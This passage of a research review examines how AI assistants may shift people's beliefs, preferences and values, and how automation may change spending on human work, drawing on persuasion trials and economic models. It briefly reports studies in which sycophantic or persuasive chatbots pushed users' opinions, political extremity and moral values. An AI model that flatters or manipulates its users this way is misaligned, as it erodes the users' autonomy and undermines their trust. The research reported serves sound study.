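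The effect seems to have depended on repeated conversations. In a parallel experiment, 1,506 people had just one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on their wish for AI companionship.

Several other results were null. A month with the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Letting the model see a user's earlier chats had few effects, but those records were only a few weeks old, so this is weak evidence about lock-in. Kirk and colleagues also let people say goodbye to their model at the end, which took extra time. Some 44 per cent did, but the rate was not significantly higher for the relationship-seeking half of the range than for the cold half. The wish for companionship was a stated intention, recorded just as people were losing daily access, and nobody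 checked whether it lasted after a few months without the model.

Longer studies exist, but they don't assign participants at random. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers AI companions, and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Sustained companionship predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Companions may crowd out friends, or people whose friendships are failing may turn to companions. The 37 per cent who came back may also be unrepresentative. The direction of any effect probably depends on the product, since *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found in a six-week randomised trial that a well-being app increased participants' sense of belonging. Both studies concern how people fare rather than what they want.

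### Whether AI makes people more alike

AI influence can push people's views together or apart, depending on what the models argue. If one popular model leaned the same way with everyone, as the opinionated writing assistants did, its users' writing and views would drift in that direction. The policy experiments hint at this. The models' advantage over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people relatively hostile to the position and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it, although Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the second group had less room to move.

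Sycophancy should instead make people's views diverge. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model left people with more extreme political views. If that happens on both the left and the right, the two sides move apart. The result also fits poorly with the Google DeepMind model of lock-in, in which an assistant holds people near their old position and never pushes them beyond it.

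Even where researchers can see people converging, it is difficult to attribute this to AI. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* analyzed ChatGPT conversations and found at most a small narrowing of what people wrote about. People also converge without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe experiments in which large, unconnected groups invented strikingly similar systems of categories, although individuals within them thought quite differently. They also point to scientists who make the same discovery almost simultaneously. To attribute growing similarity to AI, researchers need a comparison group that didn't use it, and such groups are becoming harder to find.

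Researchers use language models to measure a culture, while millions of people use the same kind of model to write and make decisions within that culture. Guilbeault and colleagues argue that the more this happens, the worse the models will predict how the culture will change. If they are right, preferences could also become harder to forecast, but the claim is theoretical and would be hard to test.

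### What changed, and for how long

The table sorts the main results by what the researchers measured. "Last measured" is the latest time anyone checked for the effect, so an effect marked "same day" may have lasted anywhere from an hour to years.

| What changed | Study | Effect | Last measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Costello and colleagues | Conspiracy beliefs fell 20 per cent | Still present at two months |
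| Belief | Kirk and colleagues | Belief in AI consciousness rose 4.9 points out of 100 | End of four weeks' use |
| Opinion | Hackenburg and colleagues | 12.9 points out of 100, falling to 1.9 | Five to ten months |
| Opinion of one's own conduct | Cheng and colleagues | 1.0 point out of 7 | Same day |
| Choice | Hackenburg and colleagues | 21 pence more of £1 donated, later undetectable | Four and a half months |
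| Stated preference | Ibrahim and colleagues | Preference for friends' advice over AI's narrowed by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale | During three weeks' use |
| Stated preference | Kirk and colleagues | Wish for AI companionship rose 5.8 points out of 100 | End of four weeks' use |
| Value | *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Moral values shifted in directions the researchers chose | Reported as lasting |

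The evidence is weaker in the lower rows of the table. AI can clearly change people's opinions, and there is reasonable evidence that weeks of use can change some preferences about AI itself. Only the last row concerns values, and a single report is weak evidence. These experiments also provide little evidence about how an assistant affects preferences unrelated to AI, such as whether to have children or which work is worth doing. Those preferences matter far more for lock-in.

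### Why short trials can't settle the question

A typical persuasion trial measures the effect of one attempt at persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), for example, participants rated an issue, encountered the model's arguments and immediately rated the issue again. A person who uses an assistant for years is influenced thousands of times, usually slightly and often in conflicting directions, and also hears from friends, newspapers and other assistants.

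Measuring how the effect of one conversation fades doesn't show how the effects of several combine. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month on the same issue, and each leaves a lasting shift of 1.9 points. After a year, her opinion will have moved about 23 points if the shifts are permanent and add together, but only 1.9 points if each conversation just renews the previous shift. The follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues is compatible with either, and they list repeated conversations among the topics for future research.

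Short trials can also overstate the danger. Researchers paid participants to engage with a concentrated argument from a model instructed to persuade them, and few people otherwise spend 14 minutes listening to software argue about policy. However, people may be less guarded with an assistant that has been useful to them for years than with an unfamiliar model in an online study.

### A study that could measure lasting preference change

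*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a similar experiment with human influencers. Researchers encouraged young American adults to follow particular video creators during the 2024 election campaign, and some participants could earn $20 from each of nine fortnightly quizzes about the creators. A placebo group followed creators who avoided politics, which let the researchers separate the effect of political content from the effect of spending more time on social media. With the quiz payments, following progressive-minded creators moved people's policy views to the left.

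Researchers could run a similar trial with AI by paying a random half of participants to start using an assistant, but they would need a very large sample. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a trial needs about 16 / d² people in each group. An effect of 0.1, half the size of those in the three-week sycophancy trial, would require about 1,600 people per group. But if the payments raised regular use only from 40 to 60 per cent, the difference between the groups would shrink to a fifth of that, 0.02, and each group would need about 40,000 people.

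It would be much cheaper to recruit people who already use an assistant and randomly vary its settings for two years. Researchers could vary its warmth and, to test for lock-in, how long it keeps old memories. Each group would need about 1,600 people at the end, which means starting with about 4,300 if they dropped out as fast as the Character.AI users.

The measurements would have to rule out other explanations for a changed choice. Every six months, each participant could receive £50 to divide between things such as AI lessons and human lessons, at fixed prices. Everyone would first read the same accurate summary of how well each kind of lesson works, so that differences in belief would matter less. Asking some questions twice in one session, as in the kidney study, would show how much of the change was noise. For the last six months, everyone would use the same version of the assistant.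 If the groups still divided their money differently at the end, the earlier settings had probably changed what people wanted.

Researchers would still have to judge whether the change was a bad one. They could ask participants at the outset which changes in themselves they would welcome, and compare the answers with what happened. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers another standard, at least for political views. It tested whether people who discussed policy proposals with one of six models changed their views in the same way as participants in earlier deliberative polls, where members of the public discuss an issue with one another. No comparable record exists of how people's preferences develop when they have good company and time to think, so somebody would have to collect one before changes in preferences could be judged this way.

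## Economic models in which preferences stay fixed and spending shifts

Automation changes prices and incomes, so it could change what people buy even if their preferences stayed the same, as when the woman learning Italian could finally afford a human tutor. Economists can therefore estimate people's preferences from past spending and use those same preferences to predict what they would buy if machines did most of the work.

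Two economists writing in 2026 take this approach but reach different conclusions. Both study human-intrinsic goods, goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as a concert or a lesson with a tutor who remembers her pupil. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas calls the part of the economy that produces them the relational sector and expects its share of spending to grow as machines make other things cheap. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, Philip Trammell expects a stream of new machine-made goods to keep drawing spending away from that sector.

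### How the same preferences can lead to different spending

In the simplest models, someone whose income doubles buys twice as much of everything, so each good keeps the same share of her budget unless prices change. Economists call such preferences homothetic. Assuming them makes the mathematics easier but is clearly wrong for food, since a family whose income doubles doesn't eat twice as much. Demand is nonhomothetic when budget shares change with income even at constant prices. Imas gives the example of American farming, which employed about 40 per cent of workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Americans eat more than they did then, but farms became far more productive and people spent most of their extra income on other things.

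Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, put this into a formula that economists can fit to data. For any two goods, the ratio of their budget shares is:

share₁ / share₂ = A · (p₁ / p₂)^(1 − s) · C^((1 − s) · (e₁ − e₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices, C is real consumption (how well off the household is after allowing for prices), and A is a constant that reflects taste. The number s is the elasticity of substitution, so when the relative price of good 1 rises by 1 per cent, people buy about s per cent less of it relative to good 2. The numbers e₁ and e₂ set how demand for each good responds as people get richer. A, s, e₁ and e₂ never change, so preferences stay fixed while spending shifts.

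Suppose good 1 is everything people buy for its human element and good 2 is everything else, with s at 0.5 and e₁ − e₂ at 0.6. Human goods start with 20 per cent of spending, so the ratio of spending on them to spending on everything else is 0.25. Automation makes people ten times better off and human goods ten times more expensive relative to the rest. The price term multiplies the ratio by 10^0.5, or 3.16, and the consumption term multiplies it by 10^0.3, or 2.00. The new ratio is 1.58, so human goods take about 61 per cent of spending.

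The price change alone would have raised the share of spending on human goods to 44 per cent, and the rise in consumption alone to 33 per cent. The price effect is often called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago, while factories make goods ever faster, so haircuts become more expensive relative to those goods. When s is below 1, people cut back on the more expensive good by less than its price rises, so they spend more on it. In the example, they buy 37 per cent fewer human goods for each unit of everything else, but each human good costs ten times as much relative to everything else.

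If s were 1.5, this effect would reverse. The tenfold rise in relative price would by itself cut the share of spending that goes to human goods from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent, because people would switch to the cheaper alternative. The forecast therefore depends on whether people see a machine's work as a replacement for a person's or as a different kind of thing.

### What past spending says about income and prices

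In the 2020 manuscript of their paper, Comin and colleagues fitted the formula to American household surveys from 1999 to 2010 and to records from 39 countries since the Second World War. They divided the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. Their estimates of s were about 0.3 for American households and 0.5 to 0.6 across countries. For the average American household, a 10 per cent rise in total spending meant about 4 per cent more food at home, 8 per cent more manufactured goods and 12 per cent more services.

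The same preferences fit people at very different incomes reasonably well. Estimates for American households above and below the median income were similar, and households in India showed nearly the same pattern. Under the formula, a good can change from a luxury to a necessity with no change in taste. In 2000, by these estimates, purchases of manufactured goods rose faster than total spending in Tanzania but more slowly in the Netherlands.

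Comin and colleagues then examined why workers had moved between sectors. Price changes alone accounted for 27 per cent of the within-country change their model predicted in services employment relative to manufacturing, and they attributed the other 73 per cent to rising income. For agriculture relative to manufacturing, income accounted for 98 per cent. Imas relies on this result but puts income's contribution at over 75 per cent, the figure in a 2019 revision of the working paper.

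Both figures, 73 and 75 per cent, are shares of what the model predicts, and the difference between them is unimportant. The formula accounted for only 29 per cent of the variation in sectors' shares around each country's own average, though this was twice as much as either of the two older formulas the researchers tried. Timo Boppart had earlier used one of those older formulas on American data and found that income and prices mattered about equally.

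The spending categories are a bigger problem for Imas. In the American household data, "services" include housing, utilities and television subscriptions as well as restaurant meals and health care. People who spend more on services as they get richer may want a larger house rather than more human attention. Even when they paid for a person's time, as with nursing, they usually had no machine to choose instead, so their past spending can't show whether they wanted a human nurse or only wanted to get better.

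The model also rules out new kinds of goods. Comin and colleagues prove that if the list of sectors is fixed and each improves at its own constant rate, then in nearly all cases a single sector ends up with almost all spending. When s is below 1, that sector tends to be one with slow technical progress and demand that grows strongly with income. Human-intrinsic goods fit that description well, so a model of this kind will favour them as long as no new kinds of goods appear.

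### Why Imas expects spending to move towards human work

Imas begins with Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making to save money, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas for each shop. He then cites the official American spending survey for 2022, in which the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education. He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

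Imas explains this using the work of the literary scholar René Girard, who argued that people want things partly because other people want them. Someone can have enough bread, but general abundance doesn't satisfy a wish to have what others can't get, because that wish is comparative. Imas infers that people will spend more on exclusive things as they get richer, and that human work is especially good at providing exclusivity.

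Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, ran four experiments on this wish. In the first, participants stated the most they would pay for a T-shirt designed for the study. In one group, the experimenters said they would randomly bar some people from buying it, and those who could still buy it offered nearly 50 per cent more. Because the draw was random, it gave no hint about the shirt's quality.

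In the second experiment, 274 people could bid up to $15 in auctions for a shirt, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. When the experimenters barred two people from a group of six, the remaining four, who knew this, bid nearly 60 per cent more on average than bidders in groups with nobody barred, although they faced less competition. When the bidders knew that the people left out wanted the shirt less than they did, bids stayed close to the ordinary level. This suggests that people valued the shirt more when those left out wanted it more.

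The third experiment, run online with a print of a painting, confirmed this. Participants offered more when more people might be barred, unless they knew that the others wanted the print less. In the fourth, 100 people named a price for the print in two situations, one in which everyone would have the chance to buy it and one in which only 60 people chosen at random would. The median offer was 50 per cent higher when only 60 would have the chance.

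Imas's essay describes the effects as a rough doubling. Chicago Booth's *How Human Psychology Explains Exclusive Brands and Exclusionary Policies* also reports a doubling for the T-shirt, with a median bid of $5 among those spared exclusion, but it seems to describe an earlier draft of the paper. The published paper's figures of about 50 per cent are probably more reliable.

These experiments concern exclusivity of any kind, but Imas also describes newer work with Graelin Mandel that involves AI. People bid for physical art prints that came with different accounts of how much AI had been involved. Offering a single copy instead of many raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent, but that of AI-generated art by only 21 per cent. Imas attributes the difference to people's feeling that AI could always make another one, however many copies exist. If both kinds of print sold for £20 when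 there were many copies, a single human-made print would sell for £28.80 and a single AI-generated one for £24.20.

That gap supports Imas, but the AI-generated print gained from exclusivity too. Companies are already good at making factory goods exclusive. Imas and Madarász themselves mention Supreme, a brand worth $2.1 billion in 2020, which sells fairly standard clothing in limited quantities at very high prices. Limited editions made entirely by machines could therefore meet a growing demand for exclusivity. None of the results Imas reports compares how much richer and poorer people will pay for exclusivity, which is the comparison that matters most for the forecast.

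Besides art, Imas counts teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as relational. In these services, the provider's attention or memory is part of what people pay for. The T-shirt experiments provide little evidence about such jobs, since few people value a nurse's care for its exclusivity.

He accepts that the labour share may fall, and argues only that demand for relational goods will keep labour a substantial part of the economy. The relational sector can be large while the labour share falls, because restaurants and theatres also pay for buildings and equipment. By Trammell's figures, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and wages in the sector make up less than 0.6 per cent of GDP. If wages took the same proportion of the 61 per cent in the earlier example, workers would receive at most about a third of all spending.

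The outcome also depends on who has the money. If the owners of machines do 90 per cent of all spending and spend 5 per cent of their share on human goods, while everyone else spends 40 per cent of theirs, human goods get only 8.5 per cent of the total. Imas limits his argument to rich countries because countries that depend on exporting standardised goods may lose that income without having rich customers at home to replace it.

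### When people prefer a human, and whether they can recognise one

The economist Daniel Susskind uses the term "preference limits" for tasks that people would rather leave to a human even when a machine could do them more productively. Sometimes the reason is aesthetic, as when someone admires a ceiling partly because a person painted it. Sometimes people value achievement. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, yet human chess is now extremely popular because spectators like to see what a person can do. Sometimes people want empathy. A dying patient may want somebody to feel for her, not just recognise that she is afraid.

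Susskind doesn't think these limits are absolute. Suppose a patient values seeing a human doctor as much as two extra percentage points on her chance of recovery. She will choose the human if an AI doctor would improve her chances by one point, and the AI if it would improve them by ten. Her preferences are the same in both cases. A forecast that relies on a preference for humans therefore needs estimates of how strong the preference is and how much better the machines will get. Susskind adds that people may come to like machine-made work for its own sake, which would change the preferences themselves.

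Experiments with art give some idea of how strongly people prefer human-made work. Columbia Business School describes research in which participants, in one exercise, valued art labelled as AI-made 62 per cent less than art labelled as human-made. But the human label raised a work's value only when people also saw works with an AI label. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, apparently an account of the same research, adds that people marked a work down even when AI had only assisted a human artist. That could be a problem for the relational sector, because most people who work in it will probably use AI for something.

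People may also say they would pay more than they actually will. *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (Porter, 2025) describes research by Martin Abel and Reed Johnson, who found that many people say they value human creative work but seem unwilling to pay more for it.

Any extra payment for human work depends on buyers knowing that a person did it. Suppose a buyer would pay £30 for a human-made print and 62 per cent less, £11.40, for an AI-made one. If she can't tell them apart and suspects that half the prints sold as human-made are fakes, she will pay about £20.70. A painter who needs £25 to cover his costs will stop selling, which raises the proportion of fakes and lowers the price again. Imas lists "provenance certifiers" among the jobs he expects to grow, and buyers in such a market would need them. A tutor who teaches in person needs no certificate, at least until robots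 can pass for people, but an online tutor may need one quite soon.

*Valuing AI Art* (2024), a plan for an experiment, proposes a good way to measure how much buyers value human origin. The researchers would find human-made and AI-made images that people can't tell apart, then auction them for real money. With no visible difference in quality, any difference in bids would be much easier to attribute to buyers' beliefs about who made the images.

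### Trammell's case that new goods will win

Trammell agrees that a preference for human work could in principle keep the labour share high. He thinks standard economic models underrate this possibility, because they combine all goods into a single "output" and often assume homothetic preferences. His own example uses a utility function of roughly this form:

U = N · [1 − exp(−K/N)] + [1 − exp(−L)]

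K is the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human-intrinsic goods. N is a ceiling, the most satisfaction that any quantity of machine-made goods could provide. Human-intrinsic goods can never add more than 1. Suppose L stays at 1, because each person has only so many hours to work, and prices reflect how much people value one more unit of each good. The share of spending on human-intrinsic goods then depends on what happens to N:

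| Machine-made goods, K | Human share if N stays at 10 | Human share if N rises in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 12% | 5% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

With N fixed, people eventually have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them, while an hour of human attention is worth as much as ever. Nearly all spending then goes to humans, even though people never prefer them very strongly. But if inventors keep raising N, people don't get tired of machine-made goods, and the human share of spending shrinks. Trammell expects something closer to the last column, because advanced AI would both make the goods and invent new ones.

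Trammell supports this with a thought experiment set in Mongolia in the year 1000. A local economist might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, and would then spend nearly everything on singers. After a thousand years of growth, singers still receive almost none of people's spending. He explains that people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace.

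Coca-Cola is his example of a product that stayed distinctive and still lost market share. The company can limit the supply of its original drink to the most profitable quantity, which workers as a whole can't do with their labour. Yet its share of American soda sales fell from over 50 per cent in 1940 to under 20 per cent now, as rivals brought out new drinks. Few of these tasted exactly like Coke, but together they drew buyers away from it.

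Trammell's argument doesn't require every invention to be more appealing than human company, but it does require inventions to keep coming at a high rate. In the formula above, if K grows from 10 to 100, N must triple to hold the human share at 9 per cent. If K then grows from 100 to 1,000, N must rise about sixfold. The richer people get, the closer the appeal of new goods must come to growing as fast as their quantity. A thousand years of economic history suggests that this can happen for a long time, but not that it can continue indefinitely.

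The analogy with Coke also has a weakness, because people can invent new human-intrinsic goods too, as they did with podcasts and fitness classes. Trammell answers that a human body and mind limit what performers can offer, while the range of possible machines is practically unlimited. But he concedes that people spend more in total on watching humans play chess than on watching computers play it, and that even an enormous investment in artificial players might not change this.

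Time also limits the relational sector, even when incomes rise, because an hour spent with a human tutor can't be spent on anything else. Suppose an hour's lesson is worth 1 to the woman learning Italian and an hour of the best machine-made entertainment is worth 0.8. She takes the lesson. If better machines raise the value of the entertainment to 1.2, she would turn down the lesson even if it were free. In Trammell's taxi example, someone who prefers a driverless Waymo likewise wouldn't take a free Uber with a human driver. The switch is all or nothing in his formula because every hour of an activity is worth the same as the one before. People get bored and would probably keep some time for each other, so the effect should be weaker than in the formula.

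Other things besides human attention will stay scarce. Trammell mentions natural beaches, historical objects and patented inventions, along with military equipment and legal services, whose value depends on having more than one's opponent. Not everyone will run out of uses for machines, either, since somebody might want to live as long as possible or fill the universe with happy artificial minds. Even competition for status may not help workers, because very rich people can compete over who owns the largest company instead of who employs the most musicians. If the people who prefer to compete this way also save the most, they will own a growing share of everything.

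Trammell concludes that a taste for human work will probably slow the fall in the labour share without reversing it, and that the share will eventually approach zero. Wages could still rise as the share falls.

### Where Imas and Trammell disagree

Imas responded in his essay that Trammell was asking about the labour share in the very long run, while he himself was asking where spending and jobs would go as AI makes standardised goods cheap. Trammell replied in a comment on the essay that, if so, his own question was the one that mattered for the labour share. Imas later accepted that he had overstated the difference. They agree that new goods will appear, but disagree about whether these will outweigh the move towards human work.

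Imas and Trammell draw opposite lessons from Hubmer. Imas emphasises Hubmer's finding that richer households buy more labour-intensive goods, so growth by itself raises demand for labour. Trammell emphasises that labour's share of American income fell even as the country got richer. In Hubmer's model, which has a fixed list of 362 goods, the fall comes from technology that made production rely more on capital. Trammell thinks much of this shift comes from new goods, because each of the 362 is a changing group of products, and the newer products tend to need less labour.

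Both readings fit the data. Hubmer's results show that the income effect exists but that other forces were stronger in recent American history. The results leave open whether those forces would still be stronger once people could buy a machine-made version of almost every service.

Imas also argues that the spending of today's very rich, who already buy handmade clothes and art, is a guide to what others will want. Trammell objects that this confuses getting richer with living in a richer age. We couldn't predict the budget of an American with $40,000 a year by looking at a lord in medieval England with the same real income. The lord employed servants and minstrels partly because nobody had invented the things she buys instead. Similarly, ordinary people in the future might be richer than today's billionaires and still spend a smaller share of their money on human attention.

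Imas answered that the comparison fails because medieval lords had no mass-produced alternatives, whereas billionaires can buy any machine-made product and still pay for human work. This is a fair point about goods that machines already make well, since a billionaire who buys a handmade suit has turned down a good factory one. It is much less persuasive for nannies, private teachers and chefs, because no machine can yet do those jobs as well, and it provides no evidence about products that don't exist yet.

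Much of the dispute is about which jobs count as relational. Trammell's historical argument is about performers, who have always received a tiny share of spending. Imas thinks performers are a poor proxy and points to care, education, hospitality and similar work, which employ nearly 50 million Americans. He expects AI to take over the routine parts of these jobs, leaving human contact as the main thing customers pay for. Trammell granted that if medicine and coffee shops are partly relational, the relational share may have risen a great deal.

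But the 50 million figure counts everyone in these sectors, including people whom customers would happily replace with machines. A patient may want a nurse to sit with her but not care who changes the drip. If only a fifth of the work in these sectors is valuable because a human does it, that work amounts to about 10 million jobs. Nobody has measured this proportion, and it probably differs a lot between a nursery and a hotel. Both economists also assume that what people want will keep guiding production, which the AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes.

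### Data that could decide between them

The most useful evidence would compare households across decades. Suppose a middle-income household today spends 10 per cent of its budget on human-intrinsic goods, and a household with three times the income spends 20 per cent. If middle incomes triple over the next thirty years, Imas's argument implies that the middle-income household's share should rise towards 20 per cent. If new goods cancel the effect of higher income, as Trammell expects, that share will stay near 10 per cent or fall. Researchers could run this test on old surveys, provided they separated human-intrinsic services such as therapy from other services such as electricity, and allowed for changes in relative prices and tastes.

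The first step would be to decide which goods are human-intrinsic. One way is to offer people a human and a machine version of the same service at the same price, with evidence that the two work equally well, and see how many choose the human. Repeating the offer with a better machine would show how much quality people will give up to have a human. Such tests are becoming possible for tutoring, taxi rides and some kinds of counselling.

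Researchers could also estimate s for a human service and its machine equivalent, rather than for broad sectors such as manufacturing and services. They could give learners a free AI tutor and randomly vary the price of human lessons. If a 10 per cent higher price reduced the number of lessons by only 3 per cent, spending on human tutors would rise as they became more expensive. If it reduced lessons by 20 per cent, spending would fall, and Baumol's cost disease would no longer help the tutors. Giving some learners extra money would show separately whether richer people buy more human lessons when the technology stays the same.

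Existing markets offer larger samples. Stanford's business school describes a study of an online image marketplace that began accepting AI-generated images in December 2022 and requires sellers to label them. The data cover more than 3.2 million images and 62,000 artists and producers, so they could show whether buyers keep paying for human work when labelled AI images are sold beside it. But a company that needs a picture of an office for its website probably cares very little who made it. Sales of portraits or wedding photographs would be a fairer test of Imas's view.

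Time-use surveys would help test Trammell's other argument. If people with access to excellent machine-made entertainment and free human services gradually spent fewer hours on the human services, low prices and high incomes wouldn't be enough to sustain the relational sector.

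## Economic models in which preferences themselves change

Imas and Trammell disagree about new goods, but both forecast spending by assuming that tastes stay as they are now. If people in the future spend fewer hours with human tutors, the reason could be that AI tutors improved while tastes stayed the same, or that a generation grew up with AI tutors and never came to want human ones. A model with fixed preferences leaves out the second possibility.

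### Why economists usually take preferences as given

Lionel Robbins gave the classic reason in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932). He defined economics as the study of how people pursue their ends with scarce means that have other uses. On this definition, an economist can work out what the woman learning Italian gives up when she pays for a human tutor, but leaves it to others to ask why she wants one and whether she should.

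There is also a practical reason to assume that preferences stay fixed. An economist who can assume a change of taste whenever a forecast fails can explain any result afterwards but predict very little. This worried Stigler and Becker. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), they proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and added accumulated experience to prices and incomes as possible explanations for changed behaviour.

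One of their examples was music. People who listen to a lot of it often come to want more, and Stigler and Becker explained this without assuming that tastes change. They argued that people want to appreciate music and get better at it with practice. Each hour of listening then yields more appreciation than before, so the same amount of appreciation takes less listening.

The same argument works for conversation in Italian. Suppose the learner divides ten free hours a week between talking to her tutor, for h hours, and watching television. Her utility is:

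U = √(S · h) + √(10 − h)

If S is her skill at Italian, her best choice is to talk for h = 10S / (1 + S) hours a week. As a beginner with S at 0.25, she talks for two hours a week. Once S reaches 4, she talks for eight. Her utility function has not changed, though her friends would say that she had developed a passion for Italian.

However, S could equally well stand for how much she likes conversation. If her skill had stayed the same and her liking had grown, the equation and her hours would be identical. The approach can also fit the opposite result. With U = −1/(S · h) − 1/(10 − h), the same gain in skill cuts her conversation from 6.7 hours to 3.3, because she now gets what she wanted in less time. If an economist infers her skill from her hours and chooses the utility function afterwards, no change in her hours could prove the explanation wrong.

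The argument becomes testable if the economist measures skill separately, for example with a comprehension test, and chooses the function in advance. Two learners with the same score, income and prices should then choose about the same number of hours of human conversation. If the one who had spent a year with an AI tutor wanted much less, that would count against fixed tastes. The economist could reply that this learner had built up another kind of experience, such as skill at enjoying machines, but if nobody can measure that skill, the theory becomes untestable again.

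### Habits that outlast the price

Habit models let past consumption raise present demand. Suppose the learner's monthly hours with an AI tutor, x, depend on the hourly price p in pounds and on her hours in the previous month:

x(t) = 4 − p(t) + 0.5 · x(t − 1)

At £3 an hour, she settles at 2 hours a month. If the service becomes free, she takes 5 hours in the first month, 6.5 in the second and eventually 8. If the £3 price then returns, she still takes 5 hours in the first month and needs about five months to get close to 2 again. Without a habit, she would return to 2 hours at once, so a temporary free offer could help researchers tell the two cases apart.

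Whether a habit counts as a change of preference depends partly on how a model defines preferences. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), by Becker and Kevin Murphy, uses a fixed utility function that includes past consumption, and assumes that people foresee how today's choices will affect what they want later. In such a model, a person's ranking of this month's options changes while her ranking of whole courses of life stays the same.

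Their theory makes the distinctive prediction that smokers will start cutting down as soon as they learn that cigarettes will cost more next year. Several studies seemed to confirm it. Auld and Grootendorst then ran the usual test on other goods in *An Empirical Analysis of Milk Addiction* (2004), and found that milk, eggs and oranges looked addictive too. Steady national sales had produced the same test result that addiction would.

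Estimates of ordinary habits also depend heavily on the data used. *Habit Formation in Consumption* (Havranek, Rusnak and Sokolova, 2017) reviews 81 studies that measure the strength of habit on a scale where 0 means no habit. Estimates averaged 0.6 in studies of national totals but only 0.1 in studies of individual households. The household figure is probably the better guide to individual people's habits, and it suggests that habits in overall spending are weak. A habit of using one service could be much stronger.

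A single choice can also change what somebody wants. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less. This happened most when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Automation will offer people many things they have no settled view about, so whether they try the human or the machine version first may affect what they come to prefer more than it would for a familiar good like bread.

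### How work and markets shape people

In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other economic institutions allocate goods and also influence people's values, tastes and personalities. People learn ways of behaving that succeed at work or in trade, then carry them into the rest of their lives and teach them to their children.

Some of the evidence came from a 1959 anthropological study in which Barry, Child and Bacon compared societies. They found that herders and farmers, who had to look after stores of food, tended to raise obedient children, while hunters and fishers tended to raise independent ones. The sociologists Melvin Kohn and Carmi Schooler later followed employed American men for ten years and found that those whose jobs called for their own judgement came to value self-direction more. The influence ran in both directions, since self-directed men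 also tended to move into such jobs.

These findings are suggestive, but they may not show that preferences changed. Somebody may bargain hard at a car dealership and give generously to her sister on the same afternoon without any change in her preferences, because the two situations call for different behaviour. Bowles therefore distinguished effects of the situation from lasting effects on the person. To show that automation had changed people's preferences, researchers would need to find that people who had worked beside machines also chose differently at home.

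Pay can also affect what people admire. Enke (2026), in *Market Prices as a Moral Currency*, surveyed people about more than 250 occupations and found that respect closely tracks income. He argues that people want to respect work that contributes to the common good, but find it hard to compare the contributions of, say, a plumber and an actuary, so they use pay as a guide. Randomly assigned information about wages affected respondents' judgements of how much an occupation contributes.

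If automation cut translators' pay, people might come to respect translation less. That would mostly be a change in their beliefs about which work is useful, but it could still influence what young people choose to learn and, over time, perhaps what they care about.

Bowles also pointed out that a policy that changes people's preferences may leave them worse off by their old preferences and better off by their new ones. Carroll and colleagues found the same ambiguity in AI assistants.

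### How preferences pass from one generation to the next

The other main family of models concerns how children acquire preferences, rather than how habits and working lives change individuals. In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and Socialization*, Bisin and Verdier trace much of this research to evidence that ethnic and religious traits persist across generations. Most economists start from the model in their 2001 paper, *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*.

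Suppose every adult has one of two traits. People with trait a want human teachers for their children, and people with trait b don't mind who or what does the teaching. The share of adults with trait a is q, and each adult has one child. A parent with trait a passes it on directly with probability da, and a parent with trait b passes on that trait with probability db. If the parent fails, the child copies an adult picked at random, who has trait a with probability q. The share of the next generation with trait a is then:

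next q = q · [da + (1 − da) · q] + (1 − q) · (1 − db) · q

The first part counts children of parents with trait a, who get it either at home or from society. The second part counts children of parents with trait b, who can get trait a only if their parents fail. Multiplying out and subtracting the present q cancels every term except those with da or db:

change in q = q · da · (1 − q) − q · db · (1 − q) = q · (1 − q) · (da − db)

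If q = 0.5, da = 0.3 and db = 0.1, the change is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, so trait a goes from 50 to 55 per cent in one generation. A count of 100 families, each with one child, gives the same answer. Of the 50 parents with trait a, 15 pass it on directly, and half of the other 35 children pick it up elsewhere, which makes 32.5 children with trait a. Of the 50 parents with trait b, five pass on trait b, and half of the other 45 children pick up trait a, which adds 22.5 for a total of 55.

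If the success rates never change, trait a passes 90 per cent in the eleventh generation and eventually takes over completely. Even a tiny lead for da would eventually have this result. That fits badly with the fact that small religious groups have lasted for centuries.

Bisin and Verdier's answer was to let parents choose how hard to try. They assume "imperfect empathy", meaning that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences. Let Δa be how much a parent with trait a would mind having a child with trait b, and define Δb likewise. If a success rate of d costs the parent d² / 2 in effort, the best choices are:

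da = (1 − q) · Δa

db = q · Δb

Parents' teaching at home makes a difference only if their child would otherwise have picked up the other trait. For parents with trait a, that chance is 1 − q, so they try harder when few people share their trait. Bisin and Verdier call this cultural substitution, because teaching at home substitutes for learning from the rest of society.

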